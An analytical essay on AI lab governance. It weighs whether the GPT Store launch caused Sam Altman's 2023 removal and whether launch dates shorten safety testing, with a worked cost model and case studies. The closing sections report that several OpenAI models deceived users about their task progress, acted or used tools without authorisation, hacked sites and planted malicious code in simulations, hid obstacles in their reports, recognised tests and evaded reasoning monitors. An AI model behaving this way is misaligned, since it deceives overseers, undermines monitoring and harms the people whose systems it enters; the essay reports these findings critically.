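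Labs can reduce this pressure by appointing overseers who have no role or financial stake in the business. But the more separate these overseers are from the business, the less they see of its daily decisions, and the more they need auditors or access to meetings. Christiano can attend the commercial board's meetings but has no vote on that board.

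## Did the GPT Store launch lead to Altman's removal?

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, eleven days after he announced the GPT Store at the company's first developer conference. Some journalists soon reported that the conference had finally prompted the directors to act. If those reports were right, the store is a rare case of a product launch triggering a leadership crisis at an AI lab.

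The directors gave almost no reasons for removing Altman, so at first outsiders could only guess. Much more information is now public. Toner gave a long interview in 2024, and Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal* published a detailed account in 2025. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation in *The New Yorker* in April 2026. A few weeks later, jurors in Musk's lawsuit heard sworn testimony from most of the people involved.

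### What the directors learned, and when

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 without telling its board. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes Toner as saying in her interview, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." She repeated this under oath in 2026. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, reports that Toner wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed, but that the incident made her think Altman did not want to help the directors oversee him.

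Shivon Zilis, also a board member then, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about ChatGPT's release "without any semblance of board communication" (The Standard, 2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she is hardly neutral. But she and Toner agree on this point, and it is one of the best-supported facts in the dispute. It is less clear that anyone meant to hide the launch, since OpenAI expected ChatGPT to attract little attention and its managers may have thought it too minor to report.

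That winter Altman told the directors that the Deployment Safety Board, the joint panel with Microsoft, had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Toner later learned that the panel had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* (2025), a summary of Hagey's work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* relays a similar account from Farrow, who adds that Toner had asked for the documentation. Both journalists may have relied on Toner, who has an interest in the matter. Still, what the panel approved is easier to check than claims about someone's character.

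Microsoft also tested an early version of GPT-4 in India before the panel had approved it. Altman briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning this. McCauley found out when an employee took her aside after a meeting and asked if she knew about "the breach", according to *New Yorker* passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI #16*. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the test among the red flags that led to Altman's removal.

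Accounts differ on how much Altman was to blame for the test itself. Mowshowitz writes in an earlier article, *OpenAI #12* (2025), that Altman allowed Microsoft to go ahead. The other summary of Hagey's work mentions only that Altman failed to tell the board. That narrower charge is safer to make because it doesn't depend on whether Altman could have stopped Microsoft.

In the summer of 2023, the directors had a new worry unrelated to products. One of them learned by chance that profits from the OpenAI Startup Fund were apparently not going to the investors who expected them. Al-Sibai (2025) recounts in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* that the board took months to find out that Altman personally owned the $175 million fund. Altman said that he didn't benefit from the fund and that the arrangement was temporary.

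Soon afterwards Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, phoned Toner and suggested that she talk to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Murati told Toner that Altman had brought a human resources representative to his one-to-one meetings with Murati for weeks, until Murati promised not to share certain information with the board.

In October Toner published the CSET paper that praised Anthropic for holding back its chatbot. She says Altman then lied to other directors to try to get her off the board, while they were "already talking pretty seriously about whether we needed to fire him".

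On 6 November Altman presented GPT-4 Turbo, a new version of GPT-4, along with custom GPTs and the store. Ten days later four of the six directors met on a video call and voted to dismiss him. They were Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. They also removed Greg Brockman, Altman's closest ally, from the board. They told Altman on the 17th. Staff and investors pressed for his return, and by the 22nd he had his job back.

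### The store as the breaking point

Kara Swisher, a technology journalist with many sources in Silicon Valley, and Alex Heath of The Verge reported that opposition to Altman's pursuit of profit had reached a crisis point at the conference. *The Washington Post* also reported unease among staff, but in December it gave more weight to complaints about how Altman treated people.

The explanation was plausible because OpenAI's staff had disagreed for years about its direction. Altman had written of "tribes" inside the company in a 2019 email, and ChatGPT's success had deepened the division between people who wanted to sell products and people who worried about what the models could do. Sutskever and his allies also objected to Altman's other commercial plans because they thought he was exploiting OpenAI's name. He was trying to raise billions of dollars from Middle Eastern state funds for an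 AI chip business, and to develop a device with Jony Ive, the former Apple designer.

The voting rules make this explanation more plausible. Dismissing Altman took four votes out of six, and he and Brockman would have voted no, so any of the other four directors could have saved him. The conference could therefore have led to his removal by changing just one director's mind.

Sutskever had wanted a new chief executive since 2022 and didn't need the developer conference to persuade him, although his is the obvious vote for it to have changed because he cared most about the research side of the company. In a deposition in October 2025, he said that he had been considering Altman's removal for "at least a year", and Bloomberg Government reports that he repeated this at the trial. He had been waiting until most of the directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after Zilis,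 Reid Hoffman and Will Hurd all left the board in 2023.

D'Angelo had a more direct interest in the store. His company, Quora, ran Poe, a service for building and sharing chatbots, so OpenAI was about to compete with him. Some observers guessed in 2023 that this had influenced his vote. But he was the only one of the four who kept his seat after Altman came back, and Altman is unlikely to have agreed to that if he thought D'Angelo was protecting a rival business.

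The eleven days between the GPT Store announcement and Altman's removal are weak evidence that one led to the other. If a company announces something notable once a month, then on more than a third of all days (11 out of 30) it will have made an announcement in the previous eleven days. OpenAI made announcements at least that often in 2023, so whenever the directors had acted, there would have been a good chance of a recent launch.

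The timing of the directors' earlier concerns is also evidence against the store launch as the cause. Their doubts about the Startup Fund go back to the summer, and Toner places the first serious talk of dismissal around the dispute over her paper. Swisher's and Heath's sources may have been right that people at OpenAI were upset about the conference. But the four directors had kept their discussions secret, so those people may not have known why the directors were about to vote.

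The directors' next actions are hard to reconcile with the idea that they removed Altman because they objected to commercial products. On 19 November they hired Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Shear denied that they had removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety, and said he had their support for selling OpenAI's models. He had only just arrived, so his account of their reasons was second-hand, but he knew what they had told him about his own job. Directors who had just dismissed Altman over the GPT Store would be unlikely to promise his successor that support.

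The same weekend, the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic. Sutskever said in his deposition that he was unhappy about the idea and the others were "a lot more supportive". Anthropic also sold a chatbot, so considering the merger doesn't look like a rejection of commerce either. Anthropic did, however, have a reputation for selling more cautiously.

### The case that it was about candour

In a brief public explanation, the directors wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work. Two months later, the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) called the reasons for the clash "speculative and vague", which was fair at the time.

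The former directors have since given more detail, and their accounts agree. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had for years withheld information, misrepresented what was happening at the company, and in some cases lied outright. She said he always had an innocent explanation, but all four directors eventually concluded that they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". McCauley testified that the board had "buckets of concerns", which Piedmont Exedra lists as resistance to oversight, lies, and worries that senior managers had brought to the board. She also described "repeated crisis events" that she attributed to Altman's behaviour.

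Most of the documents came from Sutskever. At the independent directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of turning his executives against one another. Fortune (2026) reports that he confirmed at the trial that he had written it. He sent it in a self-deleting form and didn't show it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions about removing him "disappear". He wrote a similar memo about Brockman. *The New Yorker* describes about 70 pages of material in all.

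Farrow and Marantz found no "smoking gun" in these papers, or in the notes that Dario Amodei kept before he left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of the contents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Altman had supposedly offered the same job to two people, told contradictory stories about who would appear on a live stream, and misdescribed safety requirements. Any one of these might be a misunderstanding. The directors' argument depends on how many there were, which makes it hard to present in a press release.

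According to Amodei's notes, he found a new clause in OpenAI's first deal with Microsoft as it was being completed in 2019. The clause let Microsoft block mergers, which undermined OpenAI's promise to join forces with another lab if that lab came close to building artificial general intelligence first. By his account, Altman denied that the clause existed, and Amodei had to read it aloud to him. Altman doesn't remember this. If Amodei is right, the complaint about candour dates from at least three years before ChatGPT, when OpenAI had almost nothing to sell.

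The candour explanation has some weaknesses. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats over the removal, so they have reason to defend it. Much of Sutskever's memo was also second-hand. He testified that most or all of his screenshots came from Murati, and that it hadn't occurred to him to speak to several of the people he named. He said the episode had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He thought the process had been "rushed" because the directors were inexperienced. Within days he signed the letter asking for Altman's return, which he later said he did to save the company.

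Murati's position is less clear. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "Not always" when asked whether Altman had been candid, truthful and honest with her by the autumn of 2023. She agreed that he had undermined her and set executives against one another, but she called her criticism "completely management related", so safety was evidently not her main concern. The directors had counted on her support, but she wanted Altman to stay and pressed them for a fuller justification after they dismissed him. According to the subheading of Field (2026), *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, her evidence mostly confuses "her own story". She may have believed both that Altman misled people and that sacking him would wreck the company.

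### What the WilmerHale review settled

Altman agreed to an investigation as part of the deal for his return, and the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it. The firm reported in March 2024 that trust had broken down between Altman and the former directors, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor and Summers later cited its finding that concerns about product safety or the pace of development were not the reason for his removal.

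WilmerHale's finding about the store matches what the directors who voted against Altman say, even though the review took place under the board that replaced them. Its finding that his conduct did not require dismissal leaves open whether the directors had good grounds to dismiss him. WilmerHale could reach that conclusion without finding that Altman had been candid.

Without a written report, it is hard to put much weight on the review. According to *The New Yorker*, many employees were shocked by how little OpenAI disclosed. Altman said he believed the directors who joined later had heard the findings in oral briefings. A person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". Some directors said that doubts about the review might create "a need for another investigation".

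Mowshowitz goes too far in concluding from this that the investigation was "mostly fake". WilmerHale interviewed Sutskever, and the breakdown in trust it described matches the former directors' testimony two years later. The better criticism is that only a small group can see which of the alleged lies the firm investigated and what it concluded about them.

### A struggle over roles and power

Hagey's reporting also supports the less principled explanation that people who feared for their own positions acted against Altman before he could act against them.

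Sutskever had reason to feel insecure because Altman had promised him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, that each could direct OpenAI's research. The company lost months of work to the resulting confusion. Mowshowitz writes that Sutskever then started looking for a way to replace Altman. In October 2023 Altman reduced Sutskever's role, and Sutskever took his case to other directors.

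Toner's seat was also at risk. Altman allegedly told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner to leave because of her paper, which McCauley had not said. Mowshowitz thinks this alone justified firing Altman, because a chief executive who misreports one director's views to another is interfering with the board that supervises him. At the time, Sutskever thought publishing the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and he had at one stage supported asking Toner to leave. The other directors distrusted him and worried that he was testing their loyalty on Altman's behalf.

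Altman's opponents on the board had a reason to hurry. The board had shrunk from nine members to six, and Altman had not replaced the allies who left. If he had managed to put a friend in Toner's seat, the four votes against him would have fallen to three out of six, too few to remove him. That risk explains why the directors acted in the autumn of 2023 at least as well as the conference does, even if none of them cared about the store.

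*The New Yorker* reports that when Altman became chief executive, he told Brockman and Sutskever he would resign if both of them ever asked him to. Brockman calls this an informal offer that Altman insisted on making, while Altman disputes that it was a deal. The directors were alarmed when they heard about it, because two of his colleagues had a power over him that the board didn't know about.

The power struggle is hard to separate from concerns about Altman's candour, because many of the alleged untruths were about who would hold which job. A director could see the same conversation as a lie, a manoeuvre or both. The power struggle is probably the better explanation for the timing and secrecy of the removal, but concerns about candour better explain why D'Angelo and McCauley, who weren't competing for anyone's job, voted with Sutskever and Toner.

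### GPT-4 Turbo and the safety review

One dispute does connect the developer conference with safety. Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new model didn't have to go before the Deployment Safety Board. Asked whether what Altman said was true, she said, "No." She had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel.

The model was GPT-4 Turbo. Windows Central takes the name from the *Wall Street Journal*'s account of a screenshot from Murati's Slack messages, and OpenAI's lawyer called it "the Turbo matter" when she questioned Sutskever about his memo. People often shorten the allegation to "Altman launched GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review", which combines several claims, some much better supported than others.

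| Claim | Who supports it | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Altman told Murati that lawyers had exempted the model | Murati, under oath, and a reported screenshot | Strong |
| The lawyers had not exempted it | Murati, after checking with Kwon | Fairly strong |
| Altman knew this when he told her | Murati said he wasn't telling the truth, but she couldn't see what he believed | Uncertain |
| OpenAI launched the model without the review | A premise put to Schizer by Musk's lawyer, and Mowshowitz's reading of Hagey | Weak |

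The first two claims have less independent support than they appear to, because Sutskever's memo and much of the press coverage ultimately rely on Murati. But she was there, gave her account under oath, and had little to gain from it.

The last claim would matter most to critics of OpenAI's launches, but nobody with direct knowledge has confirmed it. Molo only asked Schizer to assume it when answering a question. Mowshowitz called a decision not to use the panel "not crazy", but he was commenting on a newspaper article about a false statement. Sutskever, who put the accusation in his memo, testified that he didn't know whether the panel had reviewed the model or whether Altman had wanted a review. He said he thought he knew at the time, but had only heard it from somebody else.

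Murati testified that Altman told her the lawyers had waived the review, and that she later learned they hadn't. Her testimony doesn't establish that the review was skipped, because OpenAI could still have sent the model to the panel before launch. The panel's records would presumably show whether it did.

Even if the omission were proven, the complaint would be about a model, not the store. OpenAI announced both on the same day but could have launched either without the other.

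These episodes make the Deployment Safety Board look weak, though nobody accuses it of approving something it should have refused. Altman credited it with two approvals it hadn't given, Microsoft went ahead in India without it, and Altman later told Murati that it didn't need to see a model. Toner testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", so there is no clear-cut way to test whether they are safe, though she thought the panel's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Busy executives would have found it easy to treat the panel as optional while it was still working out how to do its job. The panel also had no reliable way to tell OpenAI's directors when someone ignored it. The directors learned about India from an employee after a meeting, and about the missing approvals because Toner asked.

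### Cause, occasion and symbol

The GPT Store was a cause of Altman's removal if the directors would have kept him without it. It was the occasion if they would have dismissed him anyway, but in a different week. It was a symbol if it affected neither the decision nor its timing, and people later used it to represent a wider disagreement.

There is hardly any good evidence that the store was a cause. The reports that favour this explanation rely on anonymous sources and date from when the directors were saying almost nothing. The vote needed four directors, and at least two of them had other serious complaints before the conference. The directors' later testimony, Shear's statement and the WilmerHale review all point to other causes, even though the directors, Shear and WilmerHale disagree about nearly everything else.

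The store could still have triggered Altman's removal, though nobody who was in the room has linked the two. The directors' complaints had built up over years, and the conference might have added the last one. But the dispute over Toner's seat and Sutskever's loss of responsibility also came shortly before the vote, and people who were in the room have linked both to it.

The GPT Store launch certainly became a symbol, partly because the directors didn't explain why they had dismissed Altman. At one meeting, Murati and other executives gave them 30 minutes to explain or resign, or the executive team would leave. They still didn't explain. Mowshowitz thinks they were largely protecting Murati, who had supplied much of their evidence, but he finds it odd that they didn't explain themselves even to her. Journalists and staff had to guess at the reason, and the conference was recent, public and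 easy to understand. A conflict between safety and profit also made more sense to outsiders than a dispute over Slack messages and the ownership of a fund.

Other launches are much more likely to have contributed to Altman's removal. The directors cited ChatGPT, the unapproved GPT-4 features and the test in India among their reasons for distrusting him, and Sutskever added GPT-4 Turbo in his memo. In each case the complaint was mainly about what Altman had said or left out. But a company that launches products often has more to tell its board, so a careless or dishonest chief executive will damage trust more there than at a quiet research lab. To that extent, critics of commercialization are right about 2023, although the GPT Store is a poor example.

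Safety concerns also seem to have played some part in the removal. Sutskever concluded that Altman's behaviour "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI". McCauley testified that she worried about the board's control over the business because the stakes for safety were about to get much higher. They could accept a particular product and still think that OpenAI needed a chief executive whose word they could rely on as its models became more powerful. Shear's denial is compatible with this because it concerned a specific disagreement.

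OpenAI opened the store on 10 January 2024, eight weeks after the vote. D'Angelo was still on the board, and there is no public sign that he tried to stop the launch.

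## Do launch dates shorten safety review?

A launch date can leave a safety review too short to find much, though nobody has proved that OpenAI skipped the review of GPT-4 Turbo altogether. Labs sometimes choose the date before testing ends, because a conference is coming up or a rival is about to release something, and the testers get whatever time is left. Critics think this has become normal. The labs reply that they test more efficiently than they used to and delay launches when they have to.

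### How long would a lab choose to test?

A small calculation shows what a deadline does to a lab's choices. All the numbers in it are illustrative. Suppose a new model has a chance *p* of containing a serious fault, which would cause a loss *L* if the lab released it. Testing finds faults at a rate *k*, and the lab fixes what it finds, so after *t* weeks the chance that the fault is still there is *p*·exp(−*kt*). Each week of delay costs the lab *c*. The lab wants to minimise

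*ct* + *pL*·exp(−*kt*)

The cost of delay grows steadily, while the expected loss falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. The total is lowest at the point where a little more testing would cost as much as it saves, which is when *c* = *kpL*·exp(−*kt*). Solving for *t* gives

*t* = ln(*kpL*/*c*) / *k*

If there is a 20% chance of a fault that would cost the lab $1 billion, testing finds the fault at a rate of 0.25 a week, and each week of delay costs $10 million, the best length of testing for the lab is ln(5)/0.25, or 6.4 weeks. A 4% chance of the fault remains at that point, because further testing would cost the lab more than it would be expected to save.

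| What changes | Testing time the lab chooses | Chance that the fault remains |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.4 weeks | 4% |
| A rival doubles the cost of delay | 3.7 weeks | 8% |
| The lab bears only half the loss | 3.7 weeks | 8% |
| Missing a conference in week 3 would cost $25 million | 3 weeks | 9% |
| Testing finds faults twice as fast | 4.6 weeks | 2% |

A rival makes delay more expensive for the lab, but not necessarily for anyone else, because most of the sales the lab loses go to the rival and customers still get a product. If the lab bears only half the loss from safety failures, it stops testing once more delay would cost it more than it saves, and other people bear the rest of the loss. Counting the whole loss, 3.7 weeks of testing costs about $117 million in total, compared with $104 million for 6.4 weeks.

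A conference works differently because the cost of missing it comes all at once. In this example, launching on the day of the conference costs about $124 million, counting delay and expected loss. Waiting for the full 6.4 weeks of testing would cost $104 million, plus $25 million for missing the event. The lab therefore saves money by halving the testing time if the conference is worth more than about $20 million to it.

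If testing gets twice as fast, a lab can test for less time and still end up with a safer product. Evidence that testers had less time therefore doesn't show that they ran fewer tests or that the lab made a worse decision. Critics need separate evidence for each of those claims. A lab can also make a bad decision without hurrying, as OpenAI did with the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o too flattering.

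### Google hurries after ChatGPT

ChatGPT's success alarmed Google, which had been building similar chatbots without releasing them. In January 2023 the *New York Times* described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI. The company had also set up a "green lane", a faster route through its product fairness and ethics reviews.

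Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public that March. Bloomberg reported a month later that one employee had told colleagues Bard was "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it. Another said its scuba diving advice could get people killed. According to Bloomberg, reviewers concluded that Bard wasn't ready, and Jen Gennai, who led Google's AI governance team, overruled them. Gennai replied that senior leaders had made the decision after seeing an expanded list of risks, and that they had limited the launch to an experiment.

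Critics rarely have evidence this good. The presentation supports the claim that reviewers got less time, because the green lane was meant to shorten reviews. The overruled assessment supports the claim that Google made a worse decision, at least if the reviewers were right. Neither shows that Google dropped particular tests.

In February, Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after an advertisement for Bard contained an error about a space telescope. Investors could see that error for themselves. Bad advice from Bard to a diver would probably have harmed Google far less than it harmed the diver, so the company had less reason to check for such advice.

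### GPT-4o and Google's conference

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week, and that staff had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. "We basically failed at the process," one employee said. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that testing took nine days, that executives had wanted to get ahead of Google, and that testers worked 20-hour days with no time to double-check their results.

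OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners. A member of the preparedness team told the *Post* that the team had completed its tests, but not in the best way.

The evidence that the safety team had less time is strong, and OpenAI hardly disputes it. The claim that the team ran fewer tests is weaker. It apparently finished its list of tests, but it had no time to repeat surprising results, which is also part of testing.

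The hardest question is whether OpenAI made a worse decision. The *Journal* reported that an analysis after the launch found that GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, the ability to change what people believe. OpenAI's August report on the model rated persuasion as "medium", which its framework at the time allowed, so a longer review would probably have led to the same decision. But OpenAI chose the launch date before it could know that. If the rating had been one grade higher, the testers would have had to bring it to managers who were days away from a launch that would upstage Google.

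### From months to days

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine its newest models. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4, and one of them said that they found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months of testing.

OpenAI answered that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. If software can do overnight what used to take people weeks, testers can find more faults in less time. But an automated test checks for something that somebody has already thought of, so it helps much less with unexpected abilities, which seem to be the kind that took two months to find in GPT-4.

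The newspaper also found signs of fewer or weaker tests. OpenAI had run some tests on nearly finished versions of its models rather than the released versions, though it said the two were basically identical. It had also made only limited use of models specially retrained to test for misuse. METR, which tests AI models independently, said it had relatively little time to test o3, a model OpenAI released that month.

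In a July 2026 memo to staff, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, confirmed part of the critics' account. He wrote that "release cycles have come down greatly" because OpenAI was training models much faster, and that the company had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). A release cycle is the time from one launch to the next. A lab can test several models at once, so shorter cycles don't have to mean shorter tests, but they probably do if the same few experienced people have to examine every model.

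This is good evidence that OpenAI's testers have less time than they had in 2023, but only partial evidence that they ran fewer tests in 2025. Neither the newspaper report nor Chen's memo identifies a model that OpenAI should have held back.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro often comes up in the same discussions, although it is evidence of late reporting rather than shortened review. Google made the model available in late March 2025 and published a short safety report about three weeks later. It told TechCrunch that it had tested the model but hadn't published a report because the release was experimental. In August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking an international promise to be open about safety.

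A late report prevents outsiders from checking how much time testers had or how many tests they ran until people are already using the model, but it isn't evidence that either was reduced. OpenAI had been even slower with GPT-4o, taking almost three months to publish the full report. It has since improved, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, the day of the launch. The card covers tests for deception, tests in realistic work settings, and evaluations by two outside organisations.

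### Rules that depend on rivals

A lab under pressure can also change its rules. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company also promised to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

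Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026 and dropped its 2023 promise to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. According to TIME, it now commits to delaying development only if its leaders think both that it is ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told the magazine that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop while its competitors continued. In return, Anthropic promised to publish more about the risks of its models.

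Both changes are based on the idea that a lab should worry about the harm it adds. If a rival already sells a model that helps people break into computers, a second one may do little extra damage. This would make *L* smaller in the calculation above, so less testing would be right for the public as well as for the lab.

This argument works best for misuse, where an attacker can switch to the other model. It works badly for faults in the model itself. If a lab's agent deletes a customer's files or breaks into another company, it doesn't help the customer that a rival's agent might have done the same. The argument also gives every lab a reason to wait for another to go first and then follow. Two labs that both reasoned this way could end up with weaker safeguards than either wanted, without breaking their own rules.

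Neither change shows that anyone shortened a test. OpenAI's rule allows it to lower its requirements but doesn't show that it has. Anthropic's old promise applied mainly to training, and its testing may not have changed. But both changes make a worse decision easier to defend later, because a lab that launches under pressure from a rival may no longer be breaking a promise. Anthropic's change is the bigger loss, since a promise to stop regardless of what others did was one of the few that competition couldn't weaken.

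### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

In July 2026 OpenAI reorganised its safety-testing staff. Heidecke left, and the safety teams began reporting to Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of both research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under her. According to PYMNTS, Chen said the change would give safety staff "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches.

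The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI broke up its preparedness team at the end of that month, weeks after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. Constantin initially repeated the story without asking OpenAI for comment, then added its denial the next day. A spokesperson said that OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself, and that all reported to Jain. The newspaper didn't withdraw its report.

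Both accounts describe senior people within existing teams who each take responsibility for one kind of risk, and nobody seems to have lost a job. They differ mostly on whether this still counts as a preparedness team.

The arrangement could help or hurt. A specialist who works alongside the people building a model may notice a problem months before a separate team would. But some dangers combine several kinds of risk, such as an agent that is both good at hacking and inclined to exceed its instructions. Constantin points out that no single team now sees all of these risks together. Jain presumably does, but she has other work. She also reports to someone responsible for research, the part of the company that produces the models she may have to hold back.

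The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public. This suggests that commercial plans influenced how OpenAI organised its safety work, but there is no evidence here that the change led to less time, fewer tests or a worse decision. Jain was the executive who explained OpenAI's decision to cancel a model two months later.

### Anthropic restricts a model

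In April 2026, Anthropic announced a powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview, but declined to sell it to the public. It said that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, and that a general release would help attackers before anyone could fix the flaws. It gave access to a few dozen organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could first find and repair flaws in their own systems.

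Anthropic tested the model, saw what it could do and chose a narrower launch than its customers wanted. This case concerns the launch decision and does not show how long the tests took. Anthropic's own staff were already using the model.

It is harder to tell how much Anthropic gave up. The restriction kept its best model from most of its customers while OpenAI was competing for them. But Anthropic may not have had the computing power to serve everybody, it planned to charge the selected organisations once their free credits ran out, and news of a model too dangerous to release was excellent publicity. A purely commercial lab might have done something similar for a few months. Still, Anthropic published a long safety report on a model most people couldn't use, and a company that only wanted publicity could have skipped the report.

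### OpenAI slows down one model and cancels the next

In August 2026, OpenAI paused parts of its work on GPT-6 Astra, its first public delay of this kind. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading lab had openly slowed a model because of what it could do in a cyberattack. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI used the delay to add safety tests. OpenAI then released the model on 3 September to a limited group of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days. Testers got more time and ran more tests, the opposite of what critics say happened with GPT-4o.

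The launch was still hurried in other ways. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI published its announcement, took it down and reposted it with different performance figures, which seemed to favour Astra. OpenAI said the figures weren't the reason for taking it down. The figures measured the model's capabilities, so they aren't evidence about its safety tests, but they suggest the company was watching its rivals closely.

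OpenAI planned to release an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but said on 28 September that it wouldn't. Jain told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

The tests had found two problems. First, GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment, or how well a model does what people want, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations* (Reece, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that this included "higher levels of deception", with the model trying to hide what it had or hadn't done during a task. The second problem, which OpenAI calls "scope authorization", was that the model would continue without asking the user's permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

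These faults were closely related to what OpenAI wanted to sell. Gangwar writes that people expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better at working without human help. Jain said that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). A customer who tests such an agent for an afternoon may like its persistence, but be unhappy to learn later that it used somebody else's account to finish the job.

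It isn't clear who made the decision. OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns and Jain explained the outcome. Under the Preparedness Framework, the choice would fall to the chief executive or someone they had named, and the board's safety committee could also have halted the release. No regulator seems to have been involved. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, calls the decision "seemingly unilateral" and credits OpenAI for it, but thinks it "incredibly worrying" that a private company made it.

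OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to go ahead. Its annual developer conference, DevDay, was the next day, and Altman was due to give the main speech. Gangwar thought the company could have announced GPT-6.1 Astra there. Reece, a software developer, expected the news to disappoint people whom Anthropic was already tempting away with a cheaper model. Jackson saw users promising to switch.

But OpenAI also faced unusual pressure to cancel the launch. The week before, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the cancellation. A launch that went wrong that week would have badly damaged OpenAI, and cancelling was sure to earn it some praise.

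The cancellation is good evidence against the claim that a launch date always takes priority, and weaker evidence about how OpenAI would behave in a quieter month. Some people suspected a publicity stunt, but Jackson considers this unlikely because investors had been reacting badly to talk of dangerous models. Reece guessed that OpenAI had arranged the newspaper interview to lower expectations for DevDay. That may well be right, but it would explain only when the news came out, and OpenAI still had to do without the model.

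### What the extra weeks achieved

OpenAI kept launching products in the meantime. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October, reports tests of another model from the same generation, GPT-6.1 Terra.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). That was 50 days after the cancellation, and about two to seven weeks later than customers would have had GPT-6.1 Astra. By OpenAI's figures, the new model beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends it for customers' "hardest projects". Jackson reports that OpenAI had planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model as the cancelled one. GPT-6.2 Astra is probably one of them. If so, the cancellation was in practice a delay for more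 training and testing.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, an improvement on GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse. But GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when it reported on its work. This is a mild form of the fault that had counted against the cancelled model, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers it in a separate section called "Blocker Deception".

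OpenAI therefore seems to have asked whether the new model behaved roughly as well as the last one it had released. This standard is practical, but it depends on the last model being good enough. On the day OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, published its tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was already selling. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, Jackson reports. It had invented false identities to deceive software developers and put malicious code into shared projects.

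GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that scores that stay level are a bad sign under these conditions, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use.

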